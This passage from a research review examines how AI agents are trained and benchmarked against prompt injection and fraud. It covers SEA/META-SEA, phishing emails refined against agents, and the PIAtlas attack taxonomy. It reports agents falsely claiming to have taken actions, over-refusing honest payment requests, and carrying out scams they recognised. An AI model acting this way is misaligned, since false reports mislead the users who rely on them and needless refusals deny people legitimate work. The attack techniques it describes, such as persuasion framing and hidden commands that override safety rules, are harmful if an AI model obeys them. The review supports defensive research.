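On Qwen, the six adaptive attacks succeeded 7 times in 240 against RETA and 30 times against Meta-SecAlign. On Llama, they succeeded 9 times against RETA and 12 times against Meta-SecAlign, a difference too small to show which defence is better. The most effective attack on RETA, a genetic search, succeeded in 3 of 40 cases on Qwen and 2 of 40 on Llama.

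The gain on Qwen came with a lower task completion rate under adaptive attack, 55.8% for RETA's agent compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign's. The team found that RETA's agent sometimes refused to use outside data that the user's task required. This is a serious weakness for the invoice agent, which can't pay a bill without reading the amount in a supplier's email.

In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent wrote that the planted request was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. The judge had scored the reasoning and the other rewards had scored the final outcome, but nothing had checked whether each action followed from the reasoning before it.

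PIPETTE's results are similar. Zorz reports that fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard cases on the three models tested that way. When not under attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original model.

### Variety or task-checking

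Because RETA and PIPETTE both combine varied attacks with task-checking, we can't tell from their overall results which one matters. RETA also trained versions of Qwen3-4B with parts of its method left out. The clustered attacks in this table come from the RL-Hammer experiment.

| Training | Checks actions against the task | Held-out static ASR | Genetic search ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
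| None | no | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Clustered attacks | no | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Clustered attacks | yes | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Fixed attacks only | no | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Attacks from RETA's generator | no | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | yes | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Task-checking has the clearer effect on fixed attacks. With the same clustered attacks in training, it cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 19.6% to 4.2% and recovered some of the lost utility. An agent that checks its actions may therefore need less variety in its training attacks.

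The choice of training attacks matters more against the genetic search. Replacing fixed attacks with those from RETA's generator cut the number of lost cases from 20 of 40 to 7. Adding task-checking and the separate rewards cut it further to 3, and adding task-checking to the clustered attacks cut it from 16 to 11, but both of these drops could easily be chance.

The fall from 20 to 7 can't be credited to variety, because the attacks also differed in strength. The fixed attacks came from a few weak templates, while RETA's generator produced attacks that had worked on the model and was also rewarded for varying them. SecPO shows that attacks found by search can help a great deal without any reward for new techniques. Isolating the effect of variety would require training full defenders on equal numbers of successful attacks, with one set collected using the variety reward and the other without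 it.

Two differently trained models have the same attack success rate on held-out attacks (4.19%) and completed the same share of user tasks under those attacks (51.2%). This could be a coincidence or a copying error. If one of the figures is wrong, the comparison on fixed attacks becomes harder to interpret.

Research on jailbreaks comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. *AutoPI* cites Dabas and colleagues as finding that, with the size of the training set fixed, resistance to unseen jailbreaks improves as the training attacks cover more skills. Because the size was fixed, the improvement can't be explained by training on more examples. But a model can stop a jailbreak by refusing the request, while an agent under prompt injection still has to finish the user's work. The result therefore supports variety in general but doesn't show how much it would help an agent.

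For a developer with a limited budget, more copies of a trick that already works are the least promising use of money. The evidence favours stopping a generator once it repeats itself and spending the rest of the budget on new techniques and on task-checking.

### Whether resistance to one attack costs resistance to another

Adding new kinds of attack to training would be less useful if each one weakened the defence against the others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this trade-off must exist in a simple statistical model. In their experiments, image classifiers trained against several kinds of change to the image at once resisted each kind less well than classifiers trained on that kind alone.

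A few results from language models look similar. According to *AutoPI*, Anthropic found that training Claude to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text a user had pasted. In the SecPO experiments, training on attacks found by search instead of template attacks made the model slightly worse at resisting an attack that imitates the markers between sections. The rise on the InjecAgent family could be a third case, if it was real.

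These results show that training on one kind of attack can leave a model worse against another. They don't show that a model trained on both would have to give up some resistance to one to gain resistance to the other. Tramèr and Boneh found that kind of trade-off for images. A developer who notices the first problem can add the missing attacks to the training data.

Khan and P's experiment with Laya is a better test because it included a model trained on all four attack families. For every group of held-out attacks, that model came within 2.5 percentage points of the best single-family model. Laya is only a small classifier, but on this evidence, training on a broader set of attacks reduced performance very little.

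## Training against a simulated fraudster

So far, nearly all the training has taught agents to ignore planted instructions. The fullest experiment on training against fraud is META-SEA, which He and colleagues built on their SEA benchmark. Training reduced the share of simulated frauds that a small model fell for from 84.3% to 38.8%. But the test frauds had a lot in common with the training frauds, and the experiment didn't reserve any fraud technique for testing only.

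### A simulated phone and someone lying to it

SEA gives an agent control of more than 30 simulated apps, including banks, shops, chat apps and a password manager. All the apps draw on one invented user profile, with relatives, medical records and past payments, so the agent can check a stranger's story against it.

The 320 tasks consist of five scenarios in each of eight areas of life, at four difficulty levels and in two languages. In one area, the agent itself controls an allowance of 100,000 yuan or dollars. People wrote all the tasks from real fraud cases, with advice from anti-fraud specialists, and spent about an hour on each. GPT-5.4 plays the fraudster, following the written plan but adapting to the agent's replies, for example by switching from urgency to emotional pressure after a refusal.

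| Level | What the fraudster knows | What happens when the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost nothing | relatives and records give true answers |
| 2 | names and basic family details | relatives and records give true answers |
| 3 | medical records, past payments | nobody answers and searches find nothing |
| 4 | medical records, past payments | accomplices answer and confirm the story |

Attack success rises sharply at level 3. He and colleagues attribute this to the loss of any way to check, but the fraudster also knows much more at that level. The plan also grows from at most three requests to between five and eight, which gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Only the step from level 3 to level 4 isolates the effect of checking, and that effect varies in size by model.

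### From ¥50 to ¥5,000

In one level 4 conversation, the fraudster poses as the user's mother and writes that his father is in hospital. GLM-5, the agent, first sends ¥50 and later ¥500 for a scan and medicine. When the fraudster sends a link for a ¥1,500 deposit, the agent transfers the money directly to the fraudster instead of using the link, then sends ¥3,000 for another scan.

The next message contains a link for connecting the user's Alipay account. GLM-5 refuses, explaining that a hospital would handle this at the counter or in its own app. It identifies the phishing page but doesn't reconsider the sender, who has already received at least ¥5,000. Over the whole conversation, the agent makes six payments totalling ¥10,250, the largest being ¥5,000.

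He and colleagues repeatedly found this pattern. A trivial first payment sets a precedent for paying, and the agent then judges each new request separately, without adding up the risk across requests. No single message has to look alarming.

### Checking, and claiming to have checked

SEA reports five measures for each agent:

- the money lost, with leaked information scored separately
- the share of checkable claims that the agent verified with a tool
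- the first round in which it recognised the attack and kept refusing
- the ASR, which counts any unauthorised payment or leaked login
- the number of times it claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool

The eleven untrained models had attack success rates (ASRs) between 16.9% (GPT-6) and 84.3% (Qwen3-8B) on the Chinese tasks. On average, they verified about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. Models that checked more claims did not tend to lose fewer cases. DeepSeek-v4 verified the most, at 31.6%, and still lost 75.0% of cases, while GPT-5.4 verified 9.5% and lost 18.1%. In one level 4 conversation, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, received the same lie from each, and sent $6,550.

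Agents also often claimed to have taken actions they hadn't. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 conversations, and Gemini 3.1 made 287, so users can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did about a suspicious message. He et al. conclude that much of Opus 4.6's apparent safety comes from these false claims, but the counts alone don't establish that, since Gemini 3.1 made more of them and still lost 52.5% of cases.

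### How META-SEA trains an agent

An hour of human work per task is too slow for training, so META-SEA has GPT-5.4 write the training frauds as well as carry them out. It starts with 48 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. One round of training works like this:

1. GPT-5.4 attempts a fraud on the agent, Qwen3-8B, inside the simulated apps.
2. The program records what the agent paid, leaked and checked.
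3. GPT-5.4 reads an analysis of the conversation and rewrites the task. It tries up to five versions, stopping early if the agent has failed three times in a row or the task has almost stopped changing.
4. It adds what it has learned to a written store of attack strategies, which it uses for later tasks.
5. After all 48 tasks, the agent's weights change. The rewritten tasks carry over to the next round.

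GPT-5.4's own weights stay fixed, unlike those of the attacker in ARLAS. It improves only through its notes and its rewritten plans.

The agent receives a reward after every turn:

r_t = Σ_i r_tool(a_i) + r_resist

Each a_i is a tool call. Calling a relative or searching for a fact earns a positive reward. Sending money, opening stored passwords or submitting a form incurs a penalty that grows with the action's severity. The term r_resist is a bonus for resisting pressure. At the end, the agent gets a further +1.0 if the fraud failed and −0.5 if it succeeded.

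An agent could earn most of this reward by refusing everyone. To discourage that, two in five training conversations contain honest requests, and the agent is rewarded for carrying them out. False claims of having taken an action don't affect the reward.

The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts the weights to increase

L(θ) = E_t [ min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ]

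- ρ_t is the probability of the agent's action at step t under the new weights, divided by its probability under the old ones.
- A_t is the advantage, which measures how much better that step turned out than the average. META-SEA estimates it by comparing eight runs of the same task.
- clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
- E_t averages over the recorded steps.

If phoning the real mother went better than average, A_t is positive and the update makes such a call more likely. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, raising that probability by more than a fifth brings no further gain in the same update. This limits how much a few lucky conversations can change the agent.

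### What the training achieved

He et al. compared META-SEA with two other ways of improving the same model. OPRO leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses another language model to write and select safety prompts. Filtered fine-tuning uses META-SEA's tasks and rewards, but trains the agent only to imitate its own responses that earned a positive reward. The table shows the results on the 160 Chinese tasks. In the injection column, the fraudster's messages also include planted commands.

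| Qwen3-8B with | ASR, fraud | ASR, fraud plus injection | Average loss, fraud | Claims verified, fraud | False claims of action, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 84.3% | 86.2% | ¥3,536 | 9.9% | 120 |
| optimised prompt | 73.8% | 80.0% | ¥2,486 | 18.2% | 238 |
| filtered fine-tuning | 56.3% | 65.5% | ¥1,524 | 21.5% | 89 |
| META-SEA | 38.8% | 51.3% | ¥562 | 24.7% | 37 |

Imitating good responses accounts for 28 points of improvement, and META-SEA adds another 17.5. With 160 tasks per method, the 95% interval for META-SEA's additional gain is roughly 7 to 28 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. One reason for it may be that filtered fine-tuning never directly lowers the probability of a bad action. StruQ had the same weakness against planted instructions.

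The money lost fell by more than the success rate, so the frauds that still worked also took less. That wasn't true when the fraudster added injection, and the average loss fell only from ¥891 to ¥741. The optimised prompt helped a little with fraud but nearly doubled the false claims. Training reduced false claims to less than a third, although the reward didn't cover them.

Training hardly changed the model's general ability. Its score rose from 66.9 to 68.2 on a multilingual knowledge test and fell from 87.4 to 86.6 on a mathematics test.

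META-SEA brings an 8-billion-parameter model close to Claude Opus 4.6, which lost 35.0% of the same cases. That is still poor protection for someone's bank account, because more than a third of the frauds succeed.

### Which parts of the training mattered

To find out what each part contributes, He and colleagues retrained the model with parts removed and tested each version on 40 of the Chinese tasks. The table gives the number of successful frauds.

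| Version | Successful frauds out of 40 | Claims verified |
|---|---|---|
| META-SEA | 16 | 25.2% |
| no rewritten tasks and no stored strategies | 25 | 16.8% |
| no rewritten tasks | 20 | 22.1% |
| no stored strategies | 19 | 20.5% |
| reward for the whole conversation, not each step | 19 | 14.2% |
| weaker attacking model in training | 21 | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as the agent | 17 | 23.6% |

Most of these gaps are three to five tasks, which is too few to rank the parts. Only removing both kinds of attacker improvement stands out, but the rough 95% interval for that difference is wide, from 1 to 44 points. Step-by-step rewards affected the agent's behaviour more than its losses. Without them, the agent checked far fewer claims, presumably because it could earn the final reward just by refusing.

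More training did not keep helping. Successful frauds fell from 29 after one round to 22 after three and 16 after five, then rose to 18 after seven. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the average loss also rose from ¥580 to ¥750, and the share of claims verified fell to 20.4%. The agent may have begun to specialise in countering GPT-5.4's latest tricks, but two more successful frauds are weak evidence. When He and colleagues repeated some small tests unchanged, the attack success rate had an average standard deviation of 7.1 points, more than the 5-point rise seen here.

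The reported model comes from the fifth round and is also the best of the four on these benchmark tasks. He and colleagues state that they did not use the benchmark to choose it. If they had, the 38.8% would make the model look slightly better than it is.

### How new the test frauds were

None of the 320 benchmark tasks appeared in training, but separate tasks can still be similar.

| | Training | Test |
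|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the frauds | GPT-5.4 | people, with anti-fraud specialists |
| Who played the fraudster | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
| Apps and tools | SEA's | the same |
| Areas of life | "selected" ones, not named | all eight |
| Languages | Chinese and English | Chinese and English |
| Planted commands | none described | in half the runs |

On the four levels of novelty, this test goes beyond rewording but doesn't clearly test new techniques. The stories are new and were written by a different kind of author, but the goals are the same and the same model delivers the lies. He and colleagues did not withhold impersonated relatives, false authority or small first payments from training, and GPT-5.4 probably used all of them. Some of the eight areas may have been new to the agent, but the paper doesn't name the areas used in training, so readers can't examine those results separately.

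ASR fell from 90.0% to 41.3% on the English tasks, but half the training tasks were also in English. The agent had therefore practised in both languages, which weakens this result as evidence for He and colleagues' claim that the training generalises across languages and cultures.

The better evidence that training carries over concerns the strength of the frauds. GPT-5.4 writes mediocre scams. When He and colleagues had three language models write tasks given only an area and a difficulty level, the most successful set worked against the untrained Qwen3-8B only 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the human-written tasks. At difficulty level 4, the rates were 30% and 94.9%. The generated frauds asked for implausible sums straight away, mentioned facts that weren't in the user's profile, and used obviously fake web addresses.

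If the training tasks were that weak, the agent learned to resist strong frauds by practising on weak ones. Meta-SecAlign's training on simple templates gave it far less protection against a determined search. But GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote each of META-SEA's tasks based on what had worked, and He and colleagues don't report how strong the final versions were. We therefore don't know how much the training and test frauds differed in strength.

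Using the same fraudster in training and testing may matter more than any of this. Zhang and colleagues' agent did far worse against another model's attacks on new tasks than against the kind of attacker it had trained with, and SEA has no comparable test. An attacker could also adapt to the trained agent, as in *AgentPhishing* (2026), which refines phishing emails against the agent under test.

### Judging requests or just refusing them

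He and colleagues wrote 80 legitimate tasks, 40 in each language, to test whether the agents could tell honest requests from fraud. In each task, a real contact asks for a reasonable sum, and anyone the agent calls confirms the request. The results for the Chinese tasks are below, with the attack success rate (ASR) on frauds for comparison.

| Agent | ASR on frauds | Honest requests completed | Completed after checking | Refused |
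|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after META-SEA | 38.8% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4's low attack success rate looks much less impressive because it also refused nearly half of the honest requests. Untrained Qwen3-8B paid almost everyone without checking first. After META-SEA training, it usually checked first but still completed most honest requests, so over-refusal can't explain the fall in its attack success rate.

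Even without this training, GLM-5 achieved almost the same balance as the trained Qwen3-8B when given five safety rules in its prompt. But in the fraud tests, GLM-5 falsely claimed to have taken an action 221 times with the rules, up from 187 without them, while the trained Qwen3-8B did so 37 times.

However, the honest requests may have been too easy to recognise. They had no urgency or emotional pressure, while the frauds were full of both, so an agent that had learned to pay calm people and refuse frantic ones would do well on both sets. A request from a real mother who is frightened and can't be reached by phone would test whether the agent had learned to recognise fraud or was only reacting to tone, but the legitimate tasks don't include such a case.

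In *TeleAntiFraud 2.0*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of phone calls, one fraudulent and one lawful, that share the same people, opening and early warning signs and differ only in what the caller eventually asks for. Three simple text classifiers separated fraud perfectly from ordinary service calls, but on the paired calls their scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.68, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.5.

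Larger models often didn't distinguish fraudulent calls from legitimate ones at all. Liu and colleagues ran 27 combinations of model and prompt on one month's calls, and 15 of the combinations labelled practically every call as fraud. Because two-thirds of the calls were fraudulent, those combinations were about 67% accurate and had a respectable-looking score for catching fraud.

### Leaving out types of fraud

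Some work on scam detectors withholds kinds of fraud from training, which SEA doesn't do. In *ORACLE*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a model that tracks which apps a person uses and warns of a developing scam. Their data combine scams from police reports with logs of ordinary phone use. They retrained the model without three of the twelve scam types: fake customer service, fake shopping and fake trades inside games.

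| Test | Scams caught | False alerts | Partly visible scam periods flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types seen in training | 64.2% | 13.9% | 75.5% |
| Held-out types | 48.7% | 22.4% | 52.6% |
| Held-out types, after updating the model's notes | 56.4% | 18.1% | 67.8% |

The model caught fewer scams and raised more false alerts, so it had become worse at telling scams from legitimate cases, not just more cautious or more lenient. In the last row, Gao and colleagues gave it a fifth of the held-out cases to add to its memory and written guidance, without changing its weights. That recovered about half of the lost detections. The scam types were no longer new to the model by then, but the result suggests that a developer can respond to a new fraud faster this way than by retraining.

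Some of the original drop may have occurred because the three held-out types are harder to spot, not because they were new to the model. Gao and colleagues don't give results on those three types for a model trained on all twelve.

Liu and colleagues report a similar drop in performance on phone calls. F1, a score that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell by almost a third, from 0.883 on familiar scenarios to 0.605 on scenarios left out of training. It fell even though only the story was new, which is a smaller change than a new type of fraud.

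General knowledge may carry over to new messages better than training on a small set of examples. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a small, older language model, on 1,200 messages labelled as scam, clean or uncertain. It correctly labelled 59% of similar test messages, but 39.3% of about 60,000 messages from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, with no scam training, scored 61.0% on the first set and 59.6% on the second.

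Both models look weak on the company's messages. About 52% of the messages were scams, so always answering "scam" would have scored well above the trained BERT and come within eight points of Llama. The comparison also can't separate the effect of training from that of model size, because Topcuoglu and colleagues did not fine-tune Llama, the larger model.

Detectors may miss whole types of fraud for other reasons. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) sorts frauds against agents that spend money into twenty classes, and its detectors did no better than chance on eight of them. They did worst on the economic classes, which tools built for agent security don't cover.

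### Recognising a scam and going ahead anyway

An agent can also know that something is a scam and still fall for it. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave six untrained models ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. Every site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step. The agents completed the payment or other final action on 11% to 35% of the sites.

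Wu and colleagues then asked the same models whether each site was a scam. The models recognised between 88% and 100% of the scam sites and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the legitimate ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% of the scam sites but had fallen for 35%, so it fell for at least 33% of them despite being able to recognise them as scams when asked. Some agents noted the suspicious terms but continued, sometimes treating the user's original request as permission to accept whatever the site demanded.

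More examples of what scams look like would probably do little for these models, because they don't habitually apply what they already know in the middle of a task. META-SEA's rewards address this more directly than a detector's labels do, since the rewards depend on what the agent pays and checks. With a one-sentence warning, the agents in ScamWorld fell for fewer scams but also completed fewer tasks on legitimate sites.

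### Fraud with a planted command added

SEA's results for untrained models suggest that resisting fraud and resisting planted commands are largely separate abilities. The table shows how the attack success rate (ASR) changed when the fraudster added commands to its messages.

| Agent | Chinese, fraud | Chinese, plus injection | English, fraud | English, plus injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
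| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B after META-SEA | 38.8% | 51.3% | 41.3% | 53.1% |

Adding planted commands to the fraud attempts made GPT-5.4 far more vulnerable and Claude Opus 4.6 safer. He et al. suggest that Opus notices the injection and becomes more guarded. If so, a command alerts a model that can spot it but puts more pressure on one that can't. SEA doesn't test planted commands without a fraud, so it doesn't measure how well each model resists them alone. But if the results depended only on a general resistance to manipulation, the commands would not have shifted the two models in opposite directions.

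Like GPT-5.4, META-SEA's agent did worse with injected commands, losing 12.5 points on the Chinese tasks. It still did better than the untrained Qwen3-8B with the commands added, but the underlying fraud was the kind it had practised on, so this isn't clear evidence that it resists such commands.

The ranking of models also depends on the language. GPT-5.4 was much safer than Gemini 3.1 in Chinese and slightly less safe in English. He and colleagues conclude that resistance to fraud is tied to language and culture, but differences between the tasks may also explain the result. The team designed the Chinese and English sets separately, with different apps, social norms and patterns of escalation, so one set may be harder for some models. Across the main models, workplace frauds succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English.

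The safety prompt is the clearest example of how narrow a defence can be. It stopped nearly all plain fraud against GPT-5.4 in Chinese. Its five rules tell the agent to verify identities, guard passwords, check links and resist time pressure, but none mentions commands hidden in a message. Some of the hidden commands also told the agent to disregard its safety rules. Against attacks with these commands in English, the prompt made almost no difference. The ASR was 70.6% with it and 72.5% without it.

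## Why a model can resist one benchmark and fail another

*AgentPhishing* tested six email agents on phishing emails from public collections. All six caught every email and never followed the instructions in any of them. Four of the agents then missed more than half of a new set of emails, which a program had refined against each agent in turn. Gaps this wide between two tests of one model are common. They can come from the model, but also from the attacks a test includes, the software around the model, the number of tries and the rule for counting a failure.

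### Phishing emails refined against the agent

The agent in these tests is an inbox assistant that reads one email and picks an action from a list, such as reporting the email, replying or clicking a link. It can also draft a reply. The detection rate is the share of phishing emails that the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from. The compliance rate is the share for which it clicks a link, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. An email that the agent answers without giving anything away counts toward neither rate.

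The public emails come from collections such as TREC-05 and CEAS-08, so many are close to twenty years old. One language model writes the new emails from a page of instructions. Another edits the instructions, and the program keeps an edit only if the agent then does worse. The rules forbid planted commands, so the emails have to work by persuasion.

| Agent | Public emails detected | Public emails complied with | Refined emails detected | Refined emails complied with |
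|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 0% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 0% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 100% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Each refined set had only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so a single email moves a rate by 8 or 9 percentage points. Sonnet 5's result is more reliable than such a small set would suggest, because it also caught every email refined against the other five agents, about 70 in total. GPT-5.4 missed 6 of 11 emails but complied with only one, so whether it looks weak or fairly safe depends on the measure.

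The age of the public emails doesn't explain the gap. The writing model's unrefined emails were also new, but Qwen3.7-Plus scored only 0.12 on them, on a combined scale from 0 (no failures) to 1. It scored 0.95 on the refined emails.

How well the refined emails worked on other agents depended mostly on which agent read them. Qwen3.7-Plus complied with 58.3% of the emails refined against Grok 4.20, while Sonnet 5 complied with none. None of the six agents complied with more than 16.7% of the emails refined against Sonnet 5, but Qwen-Max, one of nine further agents, complied with 83.3%. Those nine also received emails written from general instructions based on what had worked across the six agents. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught at least 90% of these emails. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max caught fewer than 10% and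 complied with 45% to 91%.

Some of the safer agents also often reported legitimate emails. Across all seven sets of emails, GPT-5.6 caught all 82 phishing emails but reported 20 of the 58 legitimate ones. Haiku 4.5 reported only 2 legitimate emails and caught 80 of the 82 phishing emails, but it complied with 6 of the 82. At least four emails therefore count as both detected and obeyed, presumably because the agent filed each one away and also drafted an unsafe reply.

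Detection depended heavily on the type of persuasion. Many of the effective emails presented the request as the next step in work already under way. When the researchers replaced that framing with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 67% to 100%. Both agents would have scored 100% on a benchmark made up of urgent emails from supposed bosses.

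### The software and instructions around the model

Appeals to authority worked much better in an experiment on web pages. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built attacks called AgentBait by combining five kinds of persuasion with four harmful goals, such as downloading malware or disclosing a card number, and writing five versions of each combination. They set each of these 100 cases in five everyday situations, such as online shopping and answering email, and ran the tasks on five open-source browser agents, all using GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and those using forged trusted identities succeeded more than 80% of the time.

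This need not conflict with the email results. GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.4. Also, a browser agent often has to get past a pop-up or a form to finish its task, while an email agent can just archive a message.

AgentBait also leaves out the case that matters most for the invoice agent. In the benchmark, a task counts as an attack if the page contradicts what the agent knows or asks for more than the user's goal requires. A fraudulent supplier's email may do neither, since updating suppliers' details is part of the agent's job. Wu, Hong and colleagues' defence is a separate module that checks for these two kinds of conflict before each action. It cut attack success by as much as 78.1%, but it would find no conflict in such an email.

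1Password, which makes a password manager, built its SCAM benchmark around ordinary workplace tasks with a hidden threat. The agents open emails, fetch stored passwords and fill in login forms. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, models that identify phishing pages almost perfectly when asked can still carry out the scam when working as agents. The agents in ScamWorld had the same problem. A model can therefore do well on a quiz about phishing and still fail a test of its behaviour.

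1Password then gave each model a 1,200-word document on how to think about threats before acting, and critical failures fell from 65 to 2. No model's weights changed, so whoever sets up the agent can change its score substantially. But 1Password wrote both the document and the tests, so the result is weaker evidence about threats that neither covers.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured how much the instructions matter. Eleven models each judged 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten different system prompts, and had to block each email or proceed with its links. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails under one prompt and 97% under another. The averages over all eleven models show what the caution cost:

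| System prompt | Phishing let through | Honest emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Puts security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balances security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Gives only the task | 43% | 23% |
| Puts efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

Litvak then wrote a prompt telling the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. This seemed to avoid the trade-off, as GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of all the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

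The rule happened to suit the test data, in which 98.4% of honest emails had matching domains. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of 73 phishing emails that also had matching domains. It also blocked 72% of 100 extra honest emails whose domains didn't match, such as one from a colleague linking to a shared document. The prompt caused the missed phishing. When given only the task, the eleven models caught more of the 73 matching emails (81.2%) than of the other phishing emails (54.9%).

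In this case, a person wrote the shortcut into the prompt. Training can also produce a shortcut that nobody wrote, as with the StruQ and SecAlign models that ignored the last instruction. A benchmark that depends on the same assumption as the shortcut won't reveal it.

### What a benchmark leaves out

*AutoPI* describes this problem for attack techniques. Its taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six classes, one for each decision a model makes about a piece of text. An attack can interfere with how the model reads the text, who it thinks wrote it, whether it treats the text as an instruction, what reasons it sees to comply (the social-engineering class), what situation it thinks it is in, or what form its response takes. The classes contain 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques.

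Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best possible attacker who uses only class c. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set that a benchmark tests, then

min_(c∈S) R_c ≥ min_(c∈C) R_c

A benchmark that skips some attack classes gives the right worst case only if it includes the agent's weakest class. Otherwise, the agent's lowest score on the benchmark is higher than its lowest score across all classes.

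Suppose two agents face three classes. The survival rates are invented.

| | False source | Obfuscated text | Social engineering | Worst of the first two | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Agent B | 80% | 85% | 75% | 80% | 75% |

A benchmark without social engineering ranks Agent A above Agent B, and adding social-engineering attacks reverses the order. The order also reverses when a benchmark reports an average instead of a minimum, as most do. With equal numbers of attacks from each class, the average attack success rate across the first two classes is 7.5% for Agent A and 17.5% for Agent B. Across all three classes, it is 25% for Agent A and 20% for Agent B.

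Even an agent's lowest survival rate across the attack classes can overstate its robustness, because an attacker can choose a different class for each scenario. Agent A loses 5, 10 and 60 scenarios out of 100 to the three classes, so its lowest survival rate is 40%. If these scenarios don't overlap, an attacker who picks the right class each time wins 75, and Agent A's survival rate falls to 25%.

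Real models have shown such opposite weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an attacking model tried to manipulate three others in battles of up to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a protected password in 38 of 60 battles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 12 of 60. In another scenario, the attacker invoked false authority to get a weak research paper accepted. Gemini gave in 47 times out of 60, while Opus never did. The researchers chose these scenarios after seeing a large gap in smaller samples, but the gap persisted when they ran more battles.

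A defence could also fix one weakness without fixing the other. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks then fell from 13 of 45 to none in the paper scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

According to *AutoPI*, the study that introduced PIAtlas found that the usual agent benchmarks test only two to four of the six classes. Social engineering, obfuscation and false sources were far more common in attacks on a live defence than in the benchmark data.

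*AutoPI* writes an injection for every sub-technique and then revises the ones that fail. Its researchers tested it on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, against other attackers including CtH, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, and PIMiner, which collects strategies in advance. The success rates come from runs of roughly equal cost, but the technique counts for CtH and PIMiner come from longer runs.

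| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes that worked | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 10.4% | 3 | 5 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 6 | 21 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 |
| AutoPI, going through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 6 | 31 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the taxonomy search but used fewer techniques, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A developer who tested only with CtH would learn that the agent is easy to break, but would learn very little about the other ways to break it.

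*AutoPI* leads in techniques partly because the same taxonomy guided its search and scored the results. Labelling the finished texts separately reduces that problem. With 98 successes from each attacker, the lead shrinks, with *AutoPI* using 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. Against the much more robust Claude Haiku 5.5, *AutoPI* broke 6 of 97 scenarios using five classes and CtH broke 5 using four, a difference too small to rank them.

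The inequality also assumes the best possible attacker, and real attackers fall short of that. *AutoPI* cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use fake conversation turns. A perfect attacker could never do worse with more techniques to choose from, so the general attacker must have missed attacks available to it.

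### The same defence on different data

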